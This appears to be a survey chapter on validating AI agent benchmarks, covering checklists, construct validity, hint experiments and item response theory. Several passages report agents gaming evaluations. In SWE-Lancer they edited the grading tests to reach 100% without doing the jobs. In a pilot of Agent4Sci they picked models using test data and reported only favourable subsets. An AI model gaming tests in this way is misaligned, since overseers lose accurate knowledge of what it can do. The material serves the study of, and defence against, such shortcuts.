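T.5 is the most direct defence against shortcuts. It would catch the backup folder in the web-shop task if the reviewer recognised the old file as an answer. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, failed T.5 because agents could change the tests meant to grade them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without doing any of the jobs. T.5 does not cover answers that an agent remembers from training. The reporting part of the checklist addresses those with precautions such as a private set of tasks.

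T.7, T.8 and T.9 overlap. A wrong stored answer makes the verifier reject correct work, so T.7 arguably belongs with the checks on the verifier. Zhu and colleagues also used T.8 to penalise ambiguity. For example, one BIRD question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one sensible query returns both and another returns only one, but BIRD compares each result with the output of a single stored query. For T.9, builders can rerun a solver whenever something changes, whereas a human reviewer's approval goes out of date.

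T.10 has two versions. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues tell builders to look for odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. The version in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* instead checks whether the implementation is free of flaws that would let an agent pass without completing the task. The scoring of the ten benchmarks mostly follows this second version, which covers only shortcuts. The first version is more useful for finding irrelevant difficulty, because someone who investigates a surprising failure may discover that the agent ran out of memory or spent its time on a slow database.

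### Checks on the verifier and the report

The 20 outcome checks depend on how the verifier works. A verifier that compares text should accept equivalent wording and not let an agent pass by listing every possible answer. If the verifier runs tests, someone should review them and measure how much of the code they exercise. A verifier that compares the final state of an environment should accept every state that a successful agent could reach and detect unwanted changes elsewhere. Builders who use a model as the judge need evidence that its verdicts are consistent and match human ones.

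A few of these checks concern the task itself. One requires the instruction to state the answer format, which removes some irrelevant difficulty. Others require answers that are hard to guess, which removes a shortcut.

To meet the 13 reporting items, builders must publish their data and harness, describe known flaws, estimate the effect of those flaws, and give confidence intervals. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with BIRD, where the top system scored 74.9%. After allowing for wrong reference queries, they estimated its true success rate at between 66.8% and 71.4%, so it could rank anywhere from first to 13th.

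Builders should also report how people perform (R.12) and how a trivial agent performs, such as one that does nothing (R.13). R.13 takes little effort and would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, met R.13. It reported how a search engine performed on its questions.

R.5 and R.6 are the items most closely related to what a score means. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues say that these items require builders to specify the capabilities they want to evaluate and to articulate construct validity. The detailed list is less demanding. R.5 requires a clear statement of how the capabilities relate to what the benchmark measures, while R.6 requires only a statement of whether the benchmark evaluates a model or an agent framework. The R.6 distinction is useful because a score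 can depend heavily on the harness, but it doesn't address construct validity, so any argument for construct validity has to come under R.5.

All ten benchmarks passed both items, usually because a section of the paper stated the relationship. Zhu and colleagues' own model answer to R.5 for BIRD shows how little this requires. It states that BIRD evaluates agents' ability to turn plain questions into database queries, lists what the agent receives, and explains that the query must return the right answer. This describes the task clearly but gives no evidence that agents fail because they lack the ability, or that they need it to succeed. Cronbach and Meehl would have asked for such evidence, for example that the scores agree with other tests of the same skill but not with tests of different skills.

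### What the assessment found

Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one task check, seven failed at least one outcome check, and all ten failed at least one reporting item. Only Cybench passed every applicable task and outcome check.

These counts mix serious faults with minor ones, because each item is worth one point however many tasks it affects. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, is among the seven with task faults only because its instructions don't specify the versions of tools such as Python. WebArena failed six of the ten task checks. SWE-Lancer failed only two, but those two made every score on it untrustworthy.

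KernelBench tested submitted code on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues added tests for such cases and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In WebArena, faults in text matching and in the model judge inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. One task was to find how long it takes to walk from one university to another and then drive to the airport. The stored answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8. The errors in both benchmarks came from the verifier, so a better verifier would fix them.

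### OSWorld and the changing web

OSWorld tests whether agents can operate ordinary software and websites. Some of its tasks use live sites, and the verifier often checks for a particular element in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks.

They estimate that this understated the performance of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. That equals the share of tasks that were broken (13 of 46, or 28.3%), so the estimate is right only if the agent would have passed all of them on the original sites. If it would have passed half of them, its score was understated by about 14 points.

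Some of the broken tasks have a faulty verifier, and in others the task itself is at fault. If a site's owner renames a button in the page's code, an agent can still do the job, but the verifier no longer detects the result. If the owner removes the feature, nobody can do the job. T.6 would prevent both faults, because a frozen copy of the site does not change.

OSWorld passed T.8 because human experts had verified that its tasks were solvable, and they may well have been right at the time. But it failed T.9 because it had no automatic solver. If the builders had stored one and rerun it every month, they would probably have noticed most of the broken tasks soon after the sites changed.

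Real websites change constantly, so a benchmark that uses frozen copies gradually becomes a test of how well agents use an old version of the web. The copies can also have their own faults, such as the usage limits in WebArena. A builder who wants to test agents on live sites could rerun the solver before every evaluation, but couldn't compare scores from different years.

### The CVE-Bench revision

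Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. An attempt passes if the agent achieves one of several listed attack goals.

For one type of attack, the verifier searched a log for a command that such attacks use. Failed attacks could also leave that command in the log, so agents got credit for them. Zhu and colleagues put the overstatement at 32.5 percentage points. The flaw was in the verifier, and one of the outcome checks pointed to it.

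The second fault was in the environment. One goal was to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could reach that server directly, without attacking the application. In trial runs, agents met this goal every time, which made the researchers suspicious. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed the direct route. They attribute the discovery to T.9, the reference solver, but they describe inspecting outliers, which is T.10. A reference solver would not have revealed the fault, because a proper attack passes whether or not the direct route is open.

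### What full marks on the task checks leave open

Three benchmarks passed all ten task checks: Cybench, τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later found material faults in 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues' reasons for passing the benchmark help explain how this happened. It passed T.7 because expert developers had verified the original repairs, T.8 because each task came with a real repair, and T.9 because that repair could serve as a reference solver. All three reasons hold for the pylint task, even though its tests import a function whose name the instruction never gives. The original repair passes because its developer chose the name. This shows that someone who knows what the tests require can solve the task, but not that an agent could work out those requirements from the instruction or that agents need the target capability to pass.

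Zhu and colleagues marked BIRD and WebArena down on T.8 because nobody had fully checked their tasks for ambiguity. Applying T.8 as strictly to SWE-bench Verified might have exposed some of the missing facts.

Even strict reviewers find irrelevant difficulty harder to catch. Suppose the web-shop task's author deletes the backup folder but leaves the database that takes eighteen of the twenty minutes to load. The task states its tool versions and uses no outside services, and every attempt starts in a fresh container that holds no answers and never changes. The stored dates are correct, and the author's seven-line repair passes within the time limit. The task therefore passes T.1 to T.9. It also passes the second wording of T.10, because the slow database doesn't help anyone cheat. A reviewer using the first wording might find the problem, but only if the agents' failures looked odd enough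 to investigate.

None of the ten checks requires the reviewer to compare what makes a task hard with the capability the builders named under R.5. Zhu and colleagues define a valid task as one that an agent can solve if and only if the agent has the capability, but their checks test for particular ways this can fail to hold, so a task can pass them all and still be a poor test.

### Bean and colleagues' review of 445 papers

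A second set of guidance starts from construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences. To select them, the team searched 46,114 papers for keywords, used an AI model to discard unsuitable ones, and had 29 experts examine the rest. Kearns also wrote the thesis on correlations between benchmarks discussed earlier.

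| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Requires answers in a structured format, at least sometimes | 21.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when a paper gives a definition, others often disagree with it. Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, including that of "harmlessness". Their percentages are approximate, because when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

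Only about half of these papers offered evidence of construct validity, whereas all ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed passed R.5. The two assessments used different samples and different criteria. Bean and colleagues looked for evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure, while R.5 only requires a benchmark to state what it claims to measure.

Their eight recommendations for builders are to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (the presence of test questions in training data), compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify construct validity. Two of these, measuring only the phenomenon and analysing errors, deal directly with irrelevant difficulty.

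To measure only the phenomenon, builders should control for other abilities that the task requires. If a task requires background knowledge that the benchmark isn't meant to test, Bean and colleagues suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. If it requires a strict answer format, builders can test formatting alone and let models retry. In error analysis, builders then check whether models' failures correlate with an untargeted ability. If they do, the benchmark may need changing.

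Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning, as their worked example. The problems also require arithmetic, so a model could choose the right steps and fail because it multiplied badly. GSM8K's creators noticed this and gave their own model a calculator, but a score obtained without one means something slightly different. Bean and colleagues would let models answer with an expression, such as 17 × 23, and have the scoring program calculate the result, so that the score reflects reasoning without depending on any model's arithmetic.

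This advice fills the main gap in Zhu and colleagues' checklist, but it is harder to apply. A builder can confirm in an afternoon that the agent can't reach the answers. Adjusting a score for missing knowledge requires an assumption about how knowledge and reasoning combine, and the task may depend on several abilities it isn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues expect builders to make trade-offs and ask them to explain any item they skip.

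The review also offers less on environments. It has no checks for clean state, service outages or a working reference solution, so someone building an agentic benchmark needs both lists. Because it covers conference papers, it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Judging difficulty during review

Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers, in some form, most of the reasons that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found for rejecting Terminal-Bench 3 submissions, such as broken set-ups and ambiguous instructions. It has no item for the most common reason, that a task was too easy, so a benchmark of very easy tasks could satisfy all 43 items.

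The source of a task's difficulty matters more when task authors are asked for hard tasks, because they can make a task hard by leaving out facts. Checks T.1 to T.10 don't cover where difficulty comes from. Bercovich's rule that it should come from the problem and not from its surroundings fills this gap, but reviewers must still decide which difficulties belong to the problem.

Other builders have made relevance a separate part of quality control. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, a system of AI agents that builds benchmarks on request from existing data. Before writing a question, the system must describe how solving it requires the target capability. A review step then checks whether the question fits its purpose, the answer is valid, and the format is right.

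Xiong and colleagues used the system to build 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each. Two AI judges scored every question out of 100 on task alignment (whether it tests the intended ability) and, separately, on answer validity. On a benchmark about visual details, alignment averaged 100.0 and answer validity 90.1. On one about misleading audio, alignment averaged 97.8 and answer validity 100.0. From a single quality score, developers couldn't tell whether to improve a benchmark's answers, as in the first case, or its questions, as in the second.

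The high ratings are weaker evidence of alignment than they appear, because one of the two judges, GPT-6.1-Sol, also built the questions. Human reviewers checked alignment too, but on only 50 questions per benchmark. Even if 50 randomly chosen questions had no faults, almost 6% of the full set could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

The reviewers and the AI judges also assessed alignment by inspecting the questions, but inspection can't establish why models fail them. A question about a small detail in a photograph tests attention to visual detail, but models might fail it because the image is blurred. This matters especially because BenchHarness can study a model's wrong answers and write new questions that exploit the same weakness. It first confirms that the stored answers were correct, but it could still build on questions that models failed because the images were blurred.

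### How Agent4Sci applied the checklist

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called Agent4Sci and goes through Zhu and colleagues' checklist in an appendix. Agent4Sci has 25 tasks, taken from 20 published benchmarks. In each, an agent starts with the best published machine-learning model for a scientific problem, such as forecasting how much carbon forests hold or detecting cone-shaped landforms on Mars, and has twelve hours and eight powerful processors to improve the model's score.

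Zhong and colleagues first ran a pilot on 12 tasks in their original form, which they cite as their answer to the checklist's call for pilot runs. In five of the tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation severely, for example by using test data to choose its model or by reporting results only for a favourable part of the test set.

They then rebuilt the tasks. For each one, they reproduced the published result with help from Claude Opus 4.6, had two people check the set-up, and kept the test data out of the agent's container. A second agent computes the final score, and a third looks for cheating. The auditing agents caught all five known cases from the pilot and flagged none of the new runs. These steps cover most of what T.4 to T.10 require.

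The reference solver check doesn't fit this task well. Reproducing the published result shows that an agent can reach the starting score, but the task is to beat that score, and nobody knew in advance whether that was possible. The results mostly settle the question, since at least one agent improved on the starting score in all 20 benchmarks, though some of the smallest gains, around 1%, could be noise.

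Zhong and colleagues say that the main gap is the lack of a human baseline, item R.12. Improving these models well takes deep expertise in each field, and they couldn't get the right experts for long enough. They call a human baseline the most direct reference for how hard each improvement is. Without one, a 10% gain on one task might be an afternoon's work for a specialist, while a 2% gain on another might be a real advance. Starting from strong published methods helps a little, because it shows what some researchers had already achieved.

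The checklist also did not establish which capability an improvement demonstrates. Claude Opus 4.6 improved scores by 10.4% on average, but when Zhong and colleagues read what the agents had done, they found mostly standard engineering, such as adjusting settings and using larger models. Claude's 46.4% gain on the Mars benchmark came mainly from swapping in a stronger existing model. That is a fair success if the task is meant to measure the ability to improve machine-learning models, but if it is meant to measure scientific insight, the agent succeeded without it.

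Zhong and colleagues reran six benchmarks, allowing Claude Opus 4.6 to change only the settings, to see how much of its gains simple tuning could explain. Its gain on the Mars benchmark fell from 46.4% to 4.3%, so tuning explained little of it. On a genomics benchmark, the gain fell from 6.1% to 2.7%, so tuning could account for almost half. None of the ten task checks requires an experiment like this. Zhong and colleagues concede that even a score on hidden test data is an imperfect measure of real scientific progress.

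## How can a benchmark builder test where a task's difficulty comes from?

A working reference solution shows that at least one solution passes, but not why agents fail to find one. To find out why, a builder first has to say which step should be hard. The builder can then read failed attempts to see where agents got stuck, change one thing about the task and rerun it, ask qualified people to try it, or compare results across many models.

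### Where do failed attempts go wrong?

Bercovich tells reviewers to compare what went wrong in failed attempts with what the task's author said would be hard. Suppose the web-shop task's author claims the hard part is diagnosing the fault, but in every failed attempt the agent found the fault and then ran out of time because the database was slow. The task is then hard for the wrong reason, and the author has to change the instruction, the environment or the claim. The author should also write the claim down before seeing any attempts, because afterwards it is easy to interpret almost any failure as the intended one.

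*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes professional analysis tasks from public documents. In one task, a bank's allowance for credit losses (money it sets aside for loans that may go unpaid) has risen by 33%, and the agent must decide whether the loans have become riskier. The rise alone doesn't show that, because total lending grew by 39% over the same period. All six models reached this conclusion, but three of them also attributed the rise to the bank's acquisitions. The documents don't support that claim, and any answer that includes it fails under the scoring rules. Adding an unsupported claim may be a weakness worth measuring, but it is different from being unable to interpret the rise, so anyone who presented the task as a test of that interpretation would be wrong about why the three models failed.

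People can disagree about why an attempt failed, so it helps to have several people or models label the same attempts independently. *Memphis* (2026) presents a simulated task, based on an AI model's real-world attempt, in which an agent has to buy parts and get lamps made. The researchers labelled the failures in 15 attempts by each of two models, Sol and Opus, and had an instance of each model label them blind. This guards against researchers finding only the failures they expect, although the two models may overlook errors as raters that they also make as agents.

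Records can't settle every case, because some agents never reach the hard step. Finding out whether they would have managed it requires an experiment.

### Revealing one missing fact

The simplest experiment is to add a disputed fact to the instruction and see whether the pass rate jumps. In an invented example, the web-shop instruction doesn't name the folder where the verifier looks for the spreadsheet. An agent passes once in 20 attempts. After the builder adds one sentence naming the folder and changes nothing else, the agent passes 16 times in 20.

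This gap is very unlikely to be luck, since one this large would appear about twice in a million such experiments if the sentence made no difference. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's true pass rate is about 1% to 24% without the sentence and 58% to 92% with it, and the interval for the increase is 46 to 88 percentage points. With only five attempts at each version, a rise from no passes to four would give an interval of 19 to 96 points. A rise from 1 pass in 20 to 5 in 20 could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

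The jump from 1 to 16 indicates that this agent could usually do the rest of the work and that most of its failures came from not knowing the folder. It doesn't show that the original task was unfair, because a careful agent might have been able to find the folder's name in a settings file. Other agents may have failed for other reasons.

The builder should run the original version again alongside the new one. A task picked because it just scored 1 in 20 will tend to score higher next time even if nobody changes it, since bad luck probably contributed to the first result. Running both versions together also prevents a model or harness update from looking like an effect of the hint.

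### Hints that give away the skill

Suppose the builder had added a different sentence, "The fault is in the function that converts dates before the export", and the pass rate had again risen from 1 in 20 to 16 in 20. This hint removes the need to diagnose the fault, which is the capability the benchmark should test. The same rise would instead be evidence that the task was hard for the right reason.

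*Memphis* shows how hard the two cases can be to separate. Sol produced an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without a hint (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) and 9.2 with one (7.4 to 11.2), from five random starting points. The hint covers where to buy parts, who can wire them, and the fact that phone stands work well but are scarce. If the task should test whether an agent can find such things out, the low score without the hint is fair. But the hint also did more than supply missing facts. Without it, the agent misjudged information it already had, turning down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget.

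When researchers removed the workflow hints from *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science work, GPT-5.4's score on one group of coding tasks fell from 15% to 0%. The hints had included examples of how to call specialised software libraries. The researchers explain that without them, models had to reconstruct the libraries' conventions from memory. That difficulty is largely irrelevant to a test of materials science, but it could belong in a test of programming with unfamiliar libraries, if the agent could look the conventions up.

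A hint might also help just because it adds text or suggests a convenient way to write the problem down. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) controls for this using ten puzzles with two hints each. One hint states the puzzle's core rule, and the other describes only how to represent the puzzle's current state. Three models attempted every puzzle three times with no hint, with each hint alone, and with both, for 90 attempts per condition. The representation hint alone produced a gain of only 16.7%, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the rule itself. But some puzzles in the benchmark require the solver to discover the rule from a few examples, and stating the rule removes the need for the skill those puzzles test.

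*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) uses hints to distinguish what a model can't do from what it doesn't think to do. Three Claude models had to estimate unknown quantities using a simulator that was sometimes wrong. One hint gave general advice on scientific practice. A second, which did not help, warned the models to widen their estimated ranges to allow for simulator errors. The third described a strategy that another model, Astra, had used. The researchers wrote this hint after studying Astra's work on the same tasks, so they could have accidentally tailored it to those tasks. They therefore repeated the experiment on 63 new tasks, following a preregistered plan.

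Lue Chee Lip and colleagues proposed a hint experiment for Terminal-Bench but did not run it. Builders would decide on the hints in advance, reveal a little more at each stage, and repeat the trials with the same model, harness, verifier, tools and limits. If a failing agent succeeds after a small hint, it may have lacked context, but if the agent needs a lot of guidance, the difficulty probably involves more than missing context.

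A hint's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals, since one sentence can give away the whole diagnosis. It would be better to order the hints by what they reveal, starting with facts that the instruction should have contained, then facts that an expert would know, and finally the method. The hand-written hints in *ACADREASON* (2025), a benchmark of academic research problems, cover similar categories, with background information, key definitions and methods. Revealing these one at a time would show which of them the models lacked.

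### When naming the method doesn't help

Bercovich also uses hints to test the verifier. The builder temporarily names the method in the instruction and checks whether an agent can then pass. If the agent passes, the verifier accepts at least that method, and choosing it was probably the hard part. If the agent still fails, he advises examining the verifier more closely.

The agent may also be unable to carry out the method. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents the correct solutions to AI research tasks, but weak coding still held them back.

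In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents try to improve on AI research results without seeing the method that a published paper used. To separate poor ideas from poor execution, the researchers described that method's core idea to some agents. They reasoned that if the hint helped a lot, the main problem was choosing an idea, and otherwise it was probably execution. On one task, an agent with the hint built a faithful version of the method and reached a normalised score of 0.89, while the best run without the hint reached 0.90, which points to execution. But the hinted agent had finished only 5 of the 10 sub-tasks when time ran out, so the time limit may have held it back more than its engineering did. Running it again with more time would help to separate these two explanations.

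### Changing the format, limits or environment

A builder can also keep the problem the same and change the conditions around it. Buchanan and colleagues, for example, gave agents up to 32 times the usual time. For the web-shop task, the builder could load the order database in advance. The fault in the code would stay the same, so any real rise in the pass rate would come from removing the delay.

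Changing one thing at a time can mislead if a task has two obstacles and either one is enough to cause failure. Suppose the web-shop task has both a slow database and an unnamed folder. Speeding up the database alone leaves the pass rate at zero, and so does naming the folder alone, but doing both raises it to 80%. A builder who tried each change separately would conclude that neither mattered. Testing all four combinations of the two changes avoids this mistake.

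*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) examines whether language models compressed to save memory fail because they can't do arithmetic or because they can't do it while also operating tools. It uses several versions of each problem, all with the same correct answer. In the simplest version, the instruction contains the numbers. In the next two, the agent needs one or two tool calls.

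The pilot had only three problems per version, which was too few. Even if all three results had changed in the same direction, chance alone would produce that a quarter of the time, so the researchers built a larger set. They also found that the verifier for their simplest version rejected any attempt that used a tool, although the instruction didn't forbid tools. They added that rule to the instruction and reran the version. A task built to diagnose difficulty can be underspecified too, so it needs the same checks as any other.

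### Asking qualified people to attempt the task

If a qualified person passes with only the information and resources that the agent gets, the task doesn't depend on knowledge that only its author has. Bercovich wants reviewers who could solve the task and who have built a task before. He writes that experts in the subject are good at finding problems but can rarely certify that a task is correct, because that also requires knowing the many ways an agent might succeed or cheat.

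Attempting a task probably reveals more faults than reading it. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, though it used AI models instead of people. One agent writes a reference analysis, and a second works out the answers from the same evidence without seeing that analysis. The researchers took 133 defects exposed by comparing the two agents' work and asked two AI inspectors, one after the other, to find them by reading. The inspectors found 57%, partly identified another 11%, and missed 32%. They often missed cases in which the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. The experiment is biased towards attempting, because it includes only defects that the second agent's attempt had exposed, and inspectors might have found others.

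Chen and colleagues also had two people with backgrounds in finance review 186 finished tasks. The review confirmed substantive problems in 12, nine of which concerned the fairness of the scoring. The reviewers checked the sources, the conclusion and possible alternative answers, but such checks are weaker evidence that a task can be solved than solving it from the instruction alone.

A few human attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If three experts all pass, the true pass rate among such experts could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. Failures are harder to interpret because the task may be broken, or it may be hard for people in a way that matters little to an agent, such as requiring them to read thousands of pages in an afternoon.

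### What patterns of passes and failures can detect

Experiments on every task are expensive, so some researchers look for suspicious tasks in results that already exist. Their main tool is item response theory, which psychologists and educational testers developed for exams. An item is a single question or task. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, begin with its simplest curve:

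P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model passes, θ is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Researchers estimate θ for every model and b for every item by fitting them to the observed passes and failures.

A fuller version adds three numbers for each item:

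P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises. The floor, c, is the pass rate of very weak models, which would be 0.25 if they guessed blindly among four options. The ceiling, d, which Zhou and colleagues call feasibility, is the pass rate of very strong models. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a benchmark score, s = t(1 − h) + (1 − t)g, with c in place of g and d in place of 1 − h. A shortcut that weak models can use raises the floor, while an obstacle that stops strong models lowers the ceiling.

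Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the ceiling to find wrong answer keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. They fitted each question's curve twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If 0 fits better, more able models are less likely to choose the stored answer. One question in their collection shows how this can happen. It asks for the determinant of 7A, where A is a matrix (a square table of numbers) with determinant −1, but it doesn't give the size of A. The stored answer is −49, which is right only if A has two rows. Another option, −7ⁿ, is right for any number of rows, n, so a stronger model may well choose it and get no credit.

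The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them had a wrong or debatable stored answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Leaving the debatable ones aside, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong stored answer. These percentages rely on GPT-5.4's judgement of which answers were wrong, although Land and Bikel also examined the most suspicious questions by hand. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten most able models gave a different answer from the stored one, did almost as well, with wrong stored answers in 91.5% of its top 200 questions.

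The method needs results from many models. When Land and Bikel used all 114 models, 98% of the 100 questions ranked most suspicious had a wrong answer. That share fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. Running that many models on agentic tasks is expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $350 to $500 to run one agent on SWE-bench Verified, so 114 runs would cost roughly $40,000 to $57,000.

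The method also doesn't work for tasks that every model fails, because there is no difference between models for the curve to explain. Land and Bikel had to leave out 27 questions that every generative model in their panel got wrong, and they inspected those by hand.

Zhou and colleagues applied the fuller curve to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. They found low ceilings in two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, which they interpret mainly as a sign of vague or underspecified questions. That interpretation is doubtful for GPQA Diamond, because its builders kept only questions that two independent experts had answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues also had results from only 12 models, very few for estimating four numbers per question. In their results, a question too hard for all 12 models looks much like one that nobody could answer.

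Land and Bikel offer a better explanation for the six GPQA Diamond questions their method flagged, which is that weaker models guess more or less at random while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong stored answer would produce the same results, so they treat flagged questions as a list for people to review.

### Why the results can't identify the missing skill

Suppose five models attempt two tasks, and the same two pass each one. The first task requires a difficult diagnosis, and the second requires noticing that little memory is available. Any statistic calculated only from each task's passes and failures will be the same for both. Item response theory would therefore assign them the same difficulty, floor and ceiling, even though only the first tests the target capability.

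The ability θ doesn't settle where a task's difficulty comes from because, like Kearns's factors, it can partly measure how well models cope with a shared harness. A sound task that tests only diagnosis may then look like the faulty one. Adding more abilities to the statistical model, as Kearns did, can separate skills that vary independently across models, but someone still has to inspect the tasks to identify each ability. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues make a related criticism of item audits, which infer a task's properties from the same responses that produce the score.

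Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of tasks from four agentic coding benchmarks, then trained a formula to predict it from each task's instruction, code, tests and reference solution. They scored the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. For new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 with the instruction alone and 0.845 with all four sources. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, adding the other three sources raised the AUC only from 0.789 to 0.799.

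The tests and solution of a coding task can therefore reveal something about its difficulty that the instruction doesn't. But the difficulty might be irrelevant. An over-strict test like the one in the pylint task makes agents fail, which raises the estimated difficulty, and features of that test may then predict the difficulty well. Ge and colleagues also use the simplest curve, which has no ceiling, so a broken task can only appear as a very hard one. They say their results predict difficulty but can't show what causes it, and they suggest building versions of a task that differ in one respect.

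### Rating what each task demands

Another kind of outside information is a rating of the separate abilities that each item requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a system for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It uses written rubrics to rate how much each question from existing benchmarks demands different kinds of reasoning and knowledge.

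According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), researchers can use these ratings to see what a benchmark measures and to predict whether a model will succeed on a particular question. For example, a builder could rate repair tasks for how much diagnosis and how much reading they require. If, among tasks with the same diagnosis rating, agents fail more often as the reading rating rises, reading is probably adding to the difficulty. This works only if the two ratings don't always rise together.

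Ge and colleagues provide some evidence that similar ratings are informative for agentic tasks. They had a language model rate each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these ratings alone gave an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.718 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. The ratings were less useful on SWE-Bench Pro, which had contributed no training data. Their AUC there was 0.696, compared with 0.913 for a curve fitted to the actual results.

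Raters can miss faults outside the text they see. ADeLe's rubrics describe what a fully competent solver would need to answer a prompt. Someone who rates the web-shop task from its instruction alone won't know that the database takes eighteen minutes to load.

### Are longer tasks harder?

Builders often add steps to make a task harder. Chen and colleagues found this unreliable when they grouped their finance tasks by the number of items in the scoring rules and combined the results of six models.

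| Scored items | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 48.8% |
| 5–6 | 40.3% |
| 7–8 | 40.2% |
| 9–11 | 33.4% |
| 12–15 | 39.5% |
| 16–20 | 32.9% |
| 21 or more | 33.0% |

If every item were an independent chance to fail, a pass rate of 40.3% on tasks with five or six items would imply a rate of about 3% on tasks with 21. The actual rate was 33.0%, probably because many items depend on the same piece of work, so an agent that does that work correctly passes several items at once. The table can't show how adding items would affect a particular task, because the longer tasks may differ from the shorter ones in other ways.

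Chen and colleagues therefore also extended tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model building them, had already solved. They added layers of reasoning, each using the previous layer's result. Most designs failed review, leaving six extended tasks. In the system's difficulty screen, AI agents that judge tasks without solving them had predicted success rates between 17% and 78%. The model reached the correct core conclusion in all 12 runs. Even if every run had a 78% chance of success, 12 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. But reaching the core conclusion is easier than getting every scored item right, so the results don't show that the model would have passed all 12 runs in full.

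The researchers had more success when they studied what the model got wrong. They identified five kinds of judgement that change a conclusion, such as deciding which version of a company's disclosure applies, or how to apply an exact threshold to rounded figures. New tasks built around these judgements were the first on which the model reached a wrong core conclusion. The sample was small, with four tasks and eight runs, and other models may not share this one's weaknesses. Such tasks also need especially careful review, because an author can easily mistake one defensible judgement for the only correct one.
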